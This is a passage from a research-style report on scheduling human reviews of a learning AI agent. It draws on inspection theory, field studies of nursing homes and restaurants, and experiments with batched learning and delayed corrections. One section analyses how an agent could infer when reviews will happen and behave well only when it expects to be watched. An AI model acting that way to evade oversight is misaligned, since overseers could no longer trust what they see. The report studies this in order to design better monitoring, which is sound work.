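A useful guarantee requires a very large threshold, N. One of the paper's test problems is a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, where V is 1 and γ is 0.95. To bring the first term down to 0.1 with δ at 5%, N would have to be about 33 million. But in the experiments, a threshold of 20 was enough. Laroche and colleagues repeated the test 100,000 times with different logs, and the new policies were safe even on the average of the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning from the same logs sometimes produced disastrous policies because it relied on actions that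 appeared in the log only once or twice.

The theorem concerns average performance, so it doesn't rule out irreversible errors. It also covers only one update. If the agent updated itself on 30 nights, using each new policy as the next baseline, the shortfalls could add up to 30ζ, and the chance that at least one guarantee failed could reach 30δ. These 30-night bounds are our own extension of the theorem. The shop also gives up improvements in rare situations and any action the approved policy never takes. Such an action has a count of zero, so its probability stays at zero until a supervisor adds it.

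*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm whose changes are easier to review. It changes a decision only if an alternative appears in the log at least a threshold number of times and has an estimated value at least as high as the existing policy's. Otherwise it defers to the existing policy. This produces a few changes that a clinician, for example, could check. The algorithm's error bound depends on the threshold and doesn't grow with the number of states. The algorithm can learn without a formula for the existing policy, which is useful when that policy is a doctor's judgement. However, the doctor must then be available for the deferred decisions, or those decisions have to wait.

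### Taking reversible actions and queuing the rest

The agent could act freely between reviews if the supervisor could undo everything it did. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be authorized to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. They sort the actions available to AI agents into five classes and give draft labels to 536 tools.

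| Class | Effect | Suggested permission | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act | 62.1% |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Act, then notify | 5.8% |
| R2 | Correctable at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 3.4% |
| R3 | Recoverable only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 7.3% |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act alone | 21.5% |

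Of the 203 tools that change something, only 31 are in R1, and that count may be too high. Sufi reviewed all 31 along with 119 other tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and put two of the 150 in R1. An agent limited to R0 and R1 could look up orders and draft replies, but it couldn't send the replies.

The remaining actions go into a queue for the supervisor. If the supervisor judges every action correctly, the agent makes no irreversible errors between reviews. This assumes that the labels are right, that waiting does no lasting harm, and that software blocks each action until the supervisor approves it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an advisory review can record a rejection without preventing the agent from acting.

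The queue may be long. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, and the software would have requested approval for about 22% of the agents' calls, or 1.6 times per run. If each complaint resembled one of those runs, the shop's supervisor would face about 1,600 approvals a day. The estimate would be only eight a day based on Anthropic's figure of 0.8%, but that figure covered only apparently irreversible actions, while this software also requests approval for R2 and R3.

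Queuing can also delay a single task several times. If a claim needs three emails, each depending on the courier's last answer, it must wait for three reviews. The supervisor can shorten the queue by approving a class of actions in advance, such as refunds below $20, much as medical regulators can approve planned software changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority one class at a time, without treating success in one class as evidence that it will succeed in another.

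### When a rejection comes too late

An action that is easy to undo becomes harder to undo once other actions depend on it. Suppose the agent misreads a supplier's notice at 9 a.m. and changes the shop's returns deadline from 30 days to 60. The supervisor can correct the deadline that evening, but by then the agent has spent all day promising customers 60 days.

The number of actions an error affects depends on how actions build on one another. The table, derived for this report, gives the average for an error at a random point in a 1,000-action day, counting the error itself.

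| How actions depend on earlier ones | One review a day | Two reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 |
| Each builds on one random action since the last review | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Each builds on the action just before it | 500 | 250 |

In the middle row, early errors cause most of the damage. With one review a day, an error at step 10 affects 100 actions on average, and an error at step 500 affects two. A second daily review helps greatly when the work forms a single chain, but very little in the middle row.

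*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) examines how far back an agent should go when a user changes the requirements during a task. It concludes that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If an earlier action conflicts with the new requirements, the agent may be able to reverse it exactly or compensate for it, for example by cancelling a booking for a fee. If it can do neither, no planning method can fully satisfy the new requirements.

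One proof shows that the agent should return to the point just before the earliest conflicting action that it can't exactly reverse. Returning to a later point would leave the conflict in place, and going back further would waste valid work. In tests with simulated tools, this rule matched the quality of a complete restart while discarding about one-fifteenth as many finished steps.

The proof considers only plans that discard everything after a chosen point, but some of that work may be unrelated to the error. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) records which data and earlier results each step used. When a correction arrives, it stops or repeats the affected steps and keeps the others. It made 41–56% fewer calls to the language model than a full restart, and 31–44% fewer than repeating everything after the first conflict. In all 48 tests without detailed dependency records, it had to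 restart from the beginning, so the agent must keep these records as it works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback their rarest capability and explains that it is impossible without such records.

Qi and colleagues' system also uses *staging*, which means it holds back each step's outside effects until it has checked that everything the step relied on is still valid. In an example from *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026), a source table has two labels swapped. Seven steps use the table and pass every required check before a correction arrives. Because nobody has released the final report, the system can recompute the affected results, and its recommended setting changes.

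With daily review, the agent would stage its work by keeping emails in an outbox and editing a private copy of the shop's records until evening, but other people might change the originals in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the other person's work every time. Merging the versions preserved it when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a human had to resolve edits to the same line. Such conflicts would probably be common after a full day. By comparison, in the real coding sessions that Qi and colleagues examined, the agent's response ran for at most about 14 minutes after a new message arrived.

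If an effect has already left the system, the agent needs a compensating action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Planarian that records one for every remote change. This works only if those actions exist and succeed. The paper also warns that an agent restored to an earlier point may repeat an outside action unless the system has recorded which effects it already released. Without that record, the shop's agent could pay the same refund twice.

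Mistaken lessons spread the same way. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that rollback must include everything derived from a bad memory, such as later summaries. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) traces the claims and actions that used a faulty memory, keeps those with independent support, and repeats the affected work needed for a correct answer. This method could remove the 60-day deadline from the agent's notes, but the shop would still have to honour its promises or write to the customers again.

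## Theory and field data: how far apart to set reviews, and whether to announce them

If several review intervals are safe, the shop still has to weigh the cost of its supervisor's time against the cost of faults that continue between reviews. Reliability engineers have studied this tradeoff since the 1960s, treating faults as chance events, like a light bulb burning out. Economists later studied a harder case, in which the party being inspected knows the schedule and may behave better just before an inspection.

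### Faults that arise by chance

Suppose faults in the shop's agent arise at random at a rate of λ per day, and each one costs d per day until a review finds it. A review costs c and takes place every T days, so the shop spends c/T a day on reviews. A fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two reviews. It therefore goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, and undetected faults cost λdT/2 a day. The total is

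c/T + λdT/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, at

T = √(2c/(λd)).

If a review costs $200, a fault arises once every 50 days on average, and an undetected fault costs $1,000 a day, the best interval between reviews is √20 days, or about 4.5 days.

| Time between reviews | Reviews, per day | Undetected faults, per day | Total per day |
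|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $200 | $10 | $210 |
| 4.5 days | $44 | $45 | $89 |
| 7 days | $29 | $70 | $99 |
| 14 days | $14 | $140 | $154 |

Daily review costs more than twice as much as the best schedule, but weekly review costs only about 10% more than the best schedule. The total cost changes slowly near its minimum, which helps because the shop won't know its fault rate exactly. If faults are four times as common as the shop assumed, its interval is twice as long as it should be, and its total cost is 25% above the minimum. Daily review would be the best choice if an undetected fault cost $20,000 a day, or if software cut the cost of a review to $10.

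The formula is a special case of a theory that Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published in 1963. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, call it the most famous work in the field. The theory allows the fault rate to change with age, and its goal is to find the sequence of inspection dates with the lowest expected cost. It assumes that only an inspection can reveal a fault and every inspection is perfect, takes no time and does no harm.

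A textbook chapter also titled *Inspection Policies* works out the case of a constant fault rate. The exact optimum satisfies e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λc/d, which gives 4.4 days in the example. The square-root formula is a good approximation when faults are rare compared with reviews. It has the same form as the classic formula for how often a shop should reorder stock.

When the fault rate changes, the exact calculation requires trial and error to find the first inspection date. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* simplifies the calculation by treating inspections as a continuous rate per unit of time. The best rate is then √(dh/(2c)), where h is the current fault rate. Kaio and Osaki compared a method of this kind with the exact one for a machine that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. The approximate method's expected cost was within half a percent of the minimum.

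Inspections of an ageing machine should become more frequent over time, but reviews of a learning agent may need to become less frequent. If the shop's agent develops a fault every five days when it is new and every 500 days once it has experience, the best interval between reviews grows from 1.4 days to 14. Some bandit schedules also place early reviews close together, but they do so because an untested option may be very bad.

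A reviewer who misses some faults should look more often. Suppose each review takes no time and misses an existing fault with probability b, independently of the others. Kaio and Osaki found that the best interval is then √((1 − b)/(1 + b)) times what it would be if reviews caught every fault. In an earlier example, a supervisor who read 50 of 1,000 entries had about a 40% chance of noticing a fault that had spoiled ten of the 1,000. That puts b at about 60%, which halves the best interval from 4.5 days to 2.2.

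### Why the formula misleads when harm is irreversible

The formula assumes that a fault does damage at a steady rate until a review stops it. If a fault does all its harm at once, reviews can't limit the damage, however short the interval. If the damage becomes permanent only after some time, reviews can help, but the formula may still give an interval that is far too long.

Suppose a fault corrupts the shop's customer records, and the backup system overwrites the last good copy two days later. With a review every 4.5 days, about 55% of faults go unnoticed for more than two days. In 1,000 days the shop can expect 20 faults, so it will almost certainly lose its records. A review every two days would catch every fault in time if the supervisor could restore the records immediately.

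Adding a price for the lost records doesn't restore the gentle trade-off. Let L be the price and w the number of days before the damage becomes permanent. Leaving aside other costs, reviews at intervals longer than w cost

c/T + λL(1 − w/T)

per day. This derivation treats each loss as one the shop can survive and suffer again. If λLw is greater than c, the total rises as soon as T passes w, so the best interval is exactly w. If λLw is smaller than c, this harm doesn't justify any reviews at all.

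With L at $100,000, reviewing 10% too late adds about $180 a day in expected losses. Under the ordinary formula, the same mistake raises the total by less than 1%. And if the loss would put the shop out of business, an average over many such losses means little.

*Inspection Policies* offers a different target for equipment that must work in an emergency. A hospital's standby generator can fail without anyone noticing until an inspection or a power cut. The hospital can choose the longest inspection interval that keeps the chance of the generator being broken during a power cut within a set limit. If repairs are quick, that chance is about λT/2. With one fault every 50 days, inspections every 4.5 days leave a 4.5% chance that the generator is broken when the power fails. A limit of 1% requires daily inspection. The shop could schedule tests of its backups in the same way.

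### Sampling in order to adjust

A supervisor may also want to adjust an agent that has no fault. In 1970, Thomas Sheridan modelled a supervisor who samples the state of a process from time to time and, after each sample, resets the controls using the best information available. He used the model to work out how long the supervisor should wait between samples to get the highest payoff.

A sample's value is how much it improves the next control setting. To calculate it, the supervisor finds the best setting for each result the sample might show, averages the payoffs over those results, and subtracts the payoff of the best setting chosen without the sample. Statisticians call this *preposterior analysis* because it estimates the value of data before they arrive.

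For example, suppose the best voucher amount for a late parcel drifts at random, typically by $1 in a day and $2 in four days. Each day, the shop loses $10 times the square of the error in its voucher, so an amount set t days ago loses an average of $10 × t a day. If each review costs $200, the same balance as before gives an interval of √(2 × 200/10), or about 6.3 days. The example is this report's own, but it follows the model's reasoning.

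In the model, a review soon after another is wasteful because too little has drifted to change the setting much. The model also implies that a sample has no value if no result would change what the supervisor does. If the shop can change its agent's instructions only on Fridays, a Tuesday review can't improve the setting before Friday, although it may still catch a fault that requires the supervisor to stop the agent. Researchers have since tested in the laboratory how closely people follow such sampling rules.

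### When the agent responds to the schedule

In the models so far, the date of the next review does not affect how the process behaves. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm that knows the regulator's rule for scheduling inspections and adjusts its effort accordingly.

The firm's quality is either high or low. It is redrawn at random times, at rate η, and the new quality is high with probability equal to the firm's effort. The public can't see quality directly. The firm earns money in proportion to its reputation, the public's estimate of the probability that its quality is high. An inspection reveals the current quality to everyone.

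Effort today pays off only if the quality it produces lasts until the next inspection. Let τ be the time until that inspection, r the interest rate and k the cost of full effort as a share of what a perfect reputation earns. The firm works fully if, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r+η)τ)] ≥ k(r + η)/η,

where E is the average over the possible inspection dates. The left side measures how much of today's effort will still count at the inspection. It is high when an inspection is likely soon.

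With inspections at fixed dates, the firm has the least reason to work just after an inspection, so the regulator must schedule inspections close enough together to motivate it even then. As the next date approaches, the incentive becomes stronger than necessary. The regulator can save money by making the chance of inspection the same every day, which gives the firm just enough incentive at every moment.

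Suppose quality changes once every 50 days on average, interest is negligible and k is one half. Fixed inspections must then come at least every 35 days, while random inspections need to come only once every 50 days on average. The fixed schedule therefore needs 44% more inspections to produce the same effort.

Varas and colleagues prove that the regulator should instead inspect at fixed intervals if it wants information for its own sake, for example to direct pupils to better schools, and the firm needs no incentive to work. A second inspection just after the first would reveal almost nothing new, but it becomes more valuable as the old result goes out of date. Random inspections sometimes come too soon to be useful and sometimes much too late.

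When both purposes matter, the best schedule may combine the two. After each inspection, the regulator leaves the firm uninspected for a fixed period. Then it inspects some firms immediately and moves the rest to a second list, from which it picks firms at random at a constant rate. In the example above, if the fixed period were 20 days, the regulator would have to inspect 49% of firms on day 20. The others would wait another 50 days on average, so the average interval would be about 45 days.

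The choice also depends on costs and the value of information. If inspections cost little enough and information is valuable, the regulator already wants to inspect so often that the fixed schedule gives the firm enough incentive to work. If effort is costly enough, the schedule has to be random. Varas and colleagues assume that the regulator can commit to a schedule and that inspections are always accurate. They consider only schedules that lead the firm to exert full effort at all times.

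### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

In that model, the firm can restore its quality before the inspector comes, and an inspection won't reveal what happened earlier. Ball and Knoepfle consider inspections that can uncover past shirking, because the evidence of it never disappears. The agent's project ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown. Working makes a breakthrough more likely, and shirking makes a breakdown more likely. The principal pays for the inspections. If the agent fails one, the principal ends the project and the agent loses all future income from it.

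If every inspection detects any past shirking, the cheapest schedule depends on what the agent's work does. Inspections at fixed times are cheapest when work mainly produces breakthroughs, and random inspections at a constant rate are cheapest when it mainly prevents breakdowns. The schedules differ because shirking changes how long the agent expects the project to last, and therefore how much a distant inspection matters.

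An inventor who shirks makes no progress, so the project will probably still be unfinished on the inspection date, and the threat of losing it then is strong. An honest inventor may have succeeded by that date, in which case the principal doesn't have to pay for the inspection. Random dates would add early inspections, which the principal would usually have to pay for, without deterring shirking much more.

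A maintenance worker who shirks will probably cause a breakdown soon, which may end the project before a distant inspection takes place. A distant inspection is therefore a much weaker deterrent than an early one. Random inspections at a constant rate always leave some chance of an early inspection, and the occasional long gap between them saves the principal money when the worker is honest.

The following example, derived here, compares a fixed schedule of inspections every ten days to a random schedule with the lowest constant inspection rate that deters shirking equally well.

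| Main effect of work | Average project length if the agent works | Average project length if the agent shirks | Expected inspections of an honest agent: fixed schedule | Expected inspections of an honest agent: random schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces breakthroughs | 10 days | 100 days | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Prevents breakdowns | 100 days | 10 days | 9.5 | 5.8 |

If there are no breakthroughs or breakdowns, fixed and random schedules are equally good in this model. The advantage of random inspection in the model by Varas and colleagues therefore depends on what an inspection can detect. Surprise is valuable if the agent could otherwise tidy up in time, but predictable dates may be just as good or better if evidence of earlier shirking always remains.

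If inspections sometimes miss shirking, they should be further apart, because a second inspection soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new. Fixed dates then become optimal even for some maintenance work. When preventing breakdowns matters enough, the best schedule has a period without inspections, a possible inspection at the end of it, and random inspections after that. Varas and colleagues found the same form for a different reason.

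### Nursing homes between inspections

US nursing homes are a large test of how organizations respond to a partly predictable schedule. State inspectors must visit each home without warning at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. After an inspection, staff can therefore be fairly confident that another won't come for months, even though they don't know the next date.

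In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) used daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 to measure effort in 15,715 homes. Their effort index rises with several measures of staffing and falls with the use of antipsychotic drugs and physical restraints. They also followed patients through about 17 million stays in 16,516 homes from 2013 to 2019. They compared each home with itself at different times since its last inspection, after removing changes that affected all homes in a given week.

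Effort jumped during the inspection. It then stayed somewhat high for about 20 weeks, while inspectors might return to check that the home had corrected its violations. It was lowest in the middle of the cycle and rose again as the next inspection became likely. Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks followed the same pattern.

Apart from the jump in the inspection week, effort varied by only about 0.15 standard deviations over the cycle. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that a rise of one standard deviation goes with 5.4% lower mortality, so the ordinary variation corresponds to a difference in mortality of roughly 0.8%. That is small for any one patient, but the homes care for very many people.

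The researchers checked whether homes had healthier patients at some points in the cycle. They predicted each patient's survival from information recorded before admission and found no detectable change in average predicted survival over the cycle. Homes in states with shorter cycles also raised their effort sooner, as expected if they were responding to the risk of inspection. For-profit homes responded more than non-profit ones.

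Effort rose quickly when the risk of inspection increased from a low level, and more slowly when the risk was already high. Spreading the same risk evenly over the year should therefore increase total effort. Gandhi and colleagues modeled the homes' decisions to estimate by how much. All three schedules in the table use the current number of inspections.

| Schedule | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality in an average week |
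|---|---|---|
| Current, partly predictable | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same chance of inspection every week | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fixed date, known in advance | 771 | 56.3% |

The information figure is the share of the variation in quality that the regulator can account for. Making inspections unpredictable saves 92 more lives a year than the current schedule, about as many as 10% more inspections would save. In the first version of the paper, in 2025, Gandhi and colleagues put the equivalent increase in inspections at 12%. Announcing the date saves about 114 fewer lives than the current schedule. As Varas and colleagues' theory predicts, random timing improves incentives but makes information less current, although the loss of information is small here.

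The payroll records show the slackening directly, but the estimated effects on lives come from simulations of schedules that no regulator has tried on these homes. Last-minute effort may work because, in the model's estimates, a home's performance at an inspection depends mostly on its effort in the final two weeks. Nursing homes are therefore close to the case in which an agent can tidy up just before a review. They don't provide a test of the claim that fixed dates suit innovation, because their work is mainly maintenance.

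### Restaurants that see the inspector coming

Nursing homes have months to prepare, but a study of restaurants in Los Angeles County suggests that a same-day warning is enough to change what an inspector finds. Hotels, food courts and grocery stores there often contain several food businesses. When an inspector visits more than one on the same day, those inspected later may know that the inspector is in the building.

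Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, examined 9,545 inspections of 1,913 such businesses between October 2015 and March 2018. Each business was inspected at least once on a day when no others in its building were, and at least once on a day when others were. Makofske compared each business's results on the two kinds of day, controlling for the day of the week, month and year.

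When a business was the only one inspected, inspectors found 7.75% more violations and 16.3% more major critical violations, the most serious kind. The absolute differences were modest. Average violations rose by 0.28 from 3.59, and major critical violations by 0.028 from 0.17. Earlier scores didn't explain the difference.

The true effect of a warning may be larger than estimated, because the first business inspected on a shared day has no warning, and the data don't identify which one it was. On the other hand, an inspector with several businesses to visit may spend less time on each and miss more violations. The study doesn't measure how long visits last, so it can't fully separate the effect of restaurants preparing from that of inspectors rushing.

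### What carries over to a learning agent

These effects occur when those under review can tell when a review is likely and gain something by behaving differently at other times. A learning agent could meet both conditions.

The first condition is easy to meet. The shop's agent could infer the time of the evening review from a clock, its instructions or the dates of past corrections. Freezing its policy between reviews doesn't help, because a fixed policy can still produce careful work at 5 p.m. and careless work at 9 a.m.

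The second condition depends on how people train and instruct the agent. Suppose the supervisor reads only the last 50 decisions each day, and training rewards the agent for approved decisions. Training would then improve its work late in the day without directly correcting its work in the morning. If the agent can tell the two periods apart, it may learn to behave well only when someone is likely to read the result, even without any deliberate plan to deceive.

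Other parts of the theory may not apply to learning agents. A nursing home has to pay nurses to provide good care. Careful work takes an agent more computation, but this gives it a reason to be less careful only if its training or instructions favour speed. If it has no such reason, k is zero in the model by Varas and colleagues, and any schedule provides enough incentive. The supervisor can then choose review dates solely for the information they provide, which favours regular reviews.

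The consequences of a bad review also differ. A nursing home can lose its government contract, and the agent in Ball and Knoepfle's model loses its income. The shop's agent gets new instructions or more training. That prospect deters it only if it has aims that it expects the changes to frustrate. Otherwise, a review can still correct the agent, but the threat of one won't improve its behaviour beforehand. Studies of nursing homes and restaurants can't establish whether the threat of review deters software agents.

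Unlike most inspectors, the shop's supervisor can examine in the evening what the agent did that morning, provided that software outside the agent's control keeps a log of everything it does. Gandhi and colleagues could see the slackening between inspections only because payroll records covered every day. A supervisor who reads the whole log can announce the time of the review without leaving any hour unexamined. One who reads only a sample should choose the entries at random after the agent has acted, so that the agent can't know which decisions the supervisor will read, even if the reviews follow a fixed schedule.

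For the same number of reviews, random dates with a constant chance of review double the average time that a randomly timed fault goes unnoticed, from half an interval with evenly spaced reviews to a whole one. In the first example, this raises the lowest total cost from $89 to $126 a day, even after the shop shortens its average interval from 4.5 days to 3.2.

A constant chance of review also sets no upper limit on the gap between reviews. If the shop reviewed its agent at random times, once a day on average, about 5% of the gaps would be longer than three days, or roughly 50 gaps in 1,000 days. Whatever interval the shop considered safe, some gap would eventually exceed it. The shop could instead keep its daily review and add unannounced checks in between. The daily review would still limit the longest gap, and the agent could not predict when it would be unobserved.

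Deterrence works only if the agent expects to lose more at the review than it can gain beforehand, and deterrence doesn't prevent accidental errors. Surprise checks therefore can't replace approval before irreversible actions.

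## Experiments with infrequent updates and delayed supervision

In simulations, learners that update only a few times do almost as well as learners that update continually, as the theorems predict. The results are less encouraging when corrections come late or when agents work through long tasks unsupervised. Researchers have studied these conditions in separate experiments, few of which included a human supervisor.

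### Simulated learners with few batches

Gao and colleagues tested batched successive elimination on a problem with three options over 50,000 steps. The best option had an average value of 0.6 and the other two had 0.5. Each result had random noise of about one unit, ten times the gap between the best option and the others. They compared minimax, geometric and equally spaced schedules with a standard learner that saw every result immediately. The minimax schedule usually had the lowest regret of the three schedules, and four batches appeared to be enough to come close to the standard learner's performance. With two options, the algorithm also had lower regret than the earlier procedure by Perchet and colleagues.

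Gao and colleagues plot the regrets without listing them, but a direct calculation for three batches shows their approximate size. A learner that divides its choices evenly among the options loses an average of 0.067 per step, or about 3,300 if it does so for the whole run. The minimax schedule places reviews near steps 480 and 10,700. The second review usually provides enough evidence to drop both inferior options, after a loss of about 700. With equal spacing, the first review comes at step 16,700, after a loss of about 1,100.

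Equal spacing does only moderately worse here because the gap is small. If the two inferior options were each worse by a whole unit, the learner would lose about 11,000 before its first review under equal spacing. It would lose about 320 under the minimax schedule, because it would drop both options at the step 480 review.

Kalkanlı and Özgür tested batched Thompson sampling, which sets its review times during the run. They used 100,000 steps, two or five options and two kinds of reward, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. With roughly 100 batches, the method matched ordinary Thompson sampling, which updates after every step.

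The experiments also varied how much the learner had to do between reviews. In the strictest version, a review followed every cycle, which ended once the learner had used two different options. Because these cycles lengthen as the run goes on, 15 reviews were enough for the whole run in some settings, but the number varied considerably between problems. When the learner waited for a cycle count to double, the number of reviews was almost the same for every problem, and the regret was somewhat higher. A human supervisor might accept the higher regret in exchange for a predictable workload.

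The simulated learner used every result it had seen, whereas the one in the main theorems keeps only the first and last result of each cycle, so the simulated learner probably did better than the theorems suggest. The options' average values never changed in either set of simulations, so neither set tests the situation in which long batches do worst, when an option improves or deteriorates just after a review.

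### Longer tasks with few policy changes

The next experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a multi-step task from rewards. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, trained four simulated robots to move using only five to ten deployments. In each deployment, a fixed policy collected 100,000 or 200,000 steps of data. The method then built a model of how the robot moves from this data and improved the policy inside that model before the next deployment.

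Several other methods made little progress under the same limit. A standard method that updated after every step needed far less data but used between 100,000 and 500,000 deployments. An organization that wants very few reviews may therefore need many more trials, which is consistent with the theory of deployment complexity.

The theorems that require more reviews for longer tasks describe the worst case, such as a courier claim that pays nothing until all 20 steps are right. Ten deployments can be enough for a walking robot because it earns some reward for every bit of forward movement, so even a clumsy first attempt shows which movements help. The experiment doesn't show that ten reviews would be enough for a task whose only reward comes at the end.

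Xu, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning*, criticised this approach because the final rewards were often well below those of the standard method, even with ten times as much data. They studied a milder restriction, in which the learner trains continually on every new result but a separate copy of the policy chooses the actions. A rule determines when the latest version replaces that copy.

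They compared five such rules in a simulator of sepsis treatment, 56 Atari games and six robot tasks. Each rule's score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it reduces the number of policy changes, so a score of 6.91 means 1,000 times fewer changes. The score is zero if the reward falls more than 20% below that of the unrestricted learner.

| When the acting policy changes | Sepsis | Atari | Robots |
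|---|---|---|---|
| When the network's internal features have changed enough | 9.63 | 3.61 | 8.20 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 6.91 | 3.15 | 6.91 |
| When a matrix measure of information has doubled | 8.88 | 2.11 | 4.83 |
| When the chosen actions differ enough | 4.16 | 2.82 | 3.45 |
| When the count for some state and action has doubled | 0.00 | 1.81 | 1.92 |

Updating at fixed intervals worked better than both theory-based rules, except on sepsis, where the matrix rule did better. The rule based on counting state visits did worst, probably because an agent in a complicated environment rarely sees the same state twice. Xu and colleagues grouped similar states before counting, but on sepsis the policy still changed almost as often as it did with no rule. They also had to alter the matrix rule because they could not compute the determinant accurately enough in large problems. The best rule compared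 the features that the old and new networks extract from the same states. Comparing actions worked less well because a single training update could change many of them.

The calendar's safety varied by task. Its scores on sepsis and the robot tasks are exactly the logarithm of 1,000, so it kept at least 80% of the reward in all of them. Its lower average on Atari implies that it fell below 80% in roughly half of the games. The sepsis result is also weak evidence about learning, since a policy that chose treatments randomly averaged 13 out of a possible 15. Xu and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times.

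An interval of 1,000 steps between policy changes is still short for a human supervisor. A run of three million steps on an Atari game would include 3,000 policy changes, which would take more than eight years to review at one per day. The learner also received every result immediately, so the benchmark measures the effect of infrequent policy changes but not of delayed feedback.

### Corrections that come late

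Robots often learn from an expert who watches them and takes control when they go wrong. In the standard method, the robot then trains to imitate what the expert did. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied what happens when the expert steps in late. They give the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid a tree at the last moment but may not learn to stay on the path.

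They measured the effect of delayed intervention on a simulated humanoid robot, using a program as the expert because the robot is too difficult for a person to control. The program took over when the robot's recent errors added up to more than a threshold, so a higher threshold delayed the intervention. The robot received the same amount of expert data in each case. Its average reward was 4,165 with early interventions, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays. Long delays therefore reduced the reward by about 20%, and they roughly tripled how often the robot failed before the end of the task.

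To recover the loss, the researchers had the expert roughly rate how late each intervention was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a failure the expert could no longer prevent. The learner uses these ratings to estimate which earlier actions led to the intervention, and trains the robot to avoid them. With long delays, this raised the reward from 3,343 to 3,863, which closed about 63% of the gap to the result with early interventions. However, a method that learned from comparisons between pairs of the robot's attempts reached 3,739, so knowing how late the expert was added little on this task.

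The advantage was larger on a simulated motorway where people acted as the experts. After training with the standard method, the car crashed or left the road in 85% of runs, compared with 34% for the new method. When the researchers replaced the experts' ratings with a much cruder estimate of the delay, the new method's failure rate rose to 58%. At a roundabout, the new method reduced the failure rate from 36% to 24%. At a junction, it reduced the rate from 45% to 40%, but the car didn't complete more turns. These driving tests had no comparison with prompt corrections, so only the humanoid experiment measures the harm done by delay itself.

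The human experts often intervened late without meaning to. Sometimes they didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw the car making a mistake but waited to see whether it would recover. In some cases they took control too late to prevent a crash.

The delays in these experiments were measured in simulation steps, not hours. Unlike an expert who grabs the wheel, a supervisor who reads a log in the evening can't prevent the crash, but can go back through the log to the agent's first mistake and correct that decision. Daily review could therefore avoid part of the problem that Zhu and colleagues describe, if the supervisor can find that mistake.

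### How well people and AI models check

*Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972) reports a laboratory test of Thomas Sheridan's theory of when a supervisor should take a new sample. Subjects tried to follow a signal that wandered at random, deciding when to look at it again and what control setting to use until then. Each look carried a penalty, and so did the squared difference between the signal and the setting. The shop faces the same choice when the best voucher amount drifts and each review takes the supervisor's time.

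The subjects differed from the best strategy in several consistent ways, including a tendency not to choose long intervals even when those were best. Sheridan and Rouse also worked out what kind of signal would have made each subject's choices nearly right, and measured the subject's error by how much that signal differed from the real one. For example, someone who looks too often behaves as if the signal changed faster than it does.

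Under the simple cost formula for chance faults, reviewing somewhat too often adds little to the total cost. But the subjects only had to look at a signal, while the shop's supervisor has to read 1,000 decisions. People may stop checking too often when a review takes that much reading. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, approve fewer actions individually than newcomers do.

Finding the important decisions in a long record is difficult even for AI models. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions. Each record stopped just before the user gave feedback, and the model had to identify the decision that the user should check. The highest score was 0.51. When the researchers first sorted the evidence into linked groups, seven of the eight models scored higher, but the best score was still only 0.52.

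The same benchmark includes 500 software changes that altered documented behaviour while every existing test still passed. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might start accepting answers with a similar meaning. A supervisor who looked only at the test results would miss all of these changes.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs. The agents repaired software, operated computers through a text terminal or analysed biological data. Two people read each run independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on which step was the first mistake, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

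Six AI models did much worse on a selection of these runs. The best model found the exact step in 27% of the failed software runs, 32% of the failed computer runs, and 63% of the data-analysis runs, which averaged about ten steps. When answers up to three steps off were counted as correct, the best results on the longer runs rose to about half. A model could therefore often point a supervisor to roughly the right part of the log, but the supervisor would still need to read the surrounding steps.

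Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on their labelled runs, and it located mistakes better than the much larger models they compared it with. Using it to choose the best of several attempts at each task raised the success rate on one set of computer tasks from 82% to 90%. A checker like this could examine an agent's work during the day, so the agent could correct ordinary mistakes before the evening review.

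### What agents do before anyone looks

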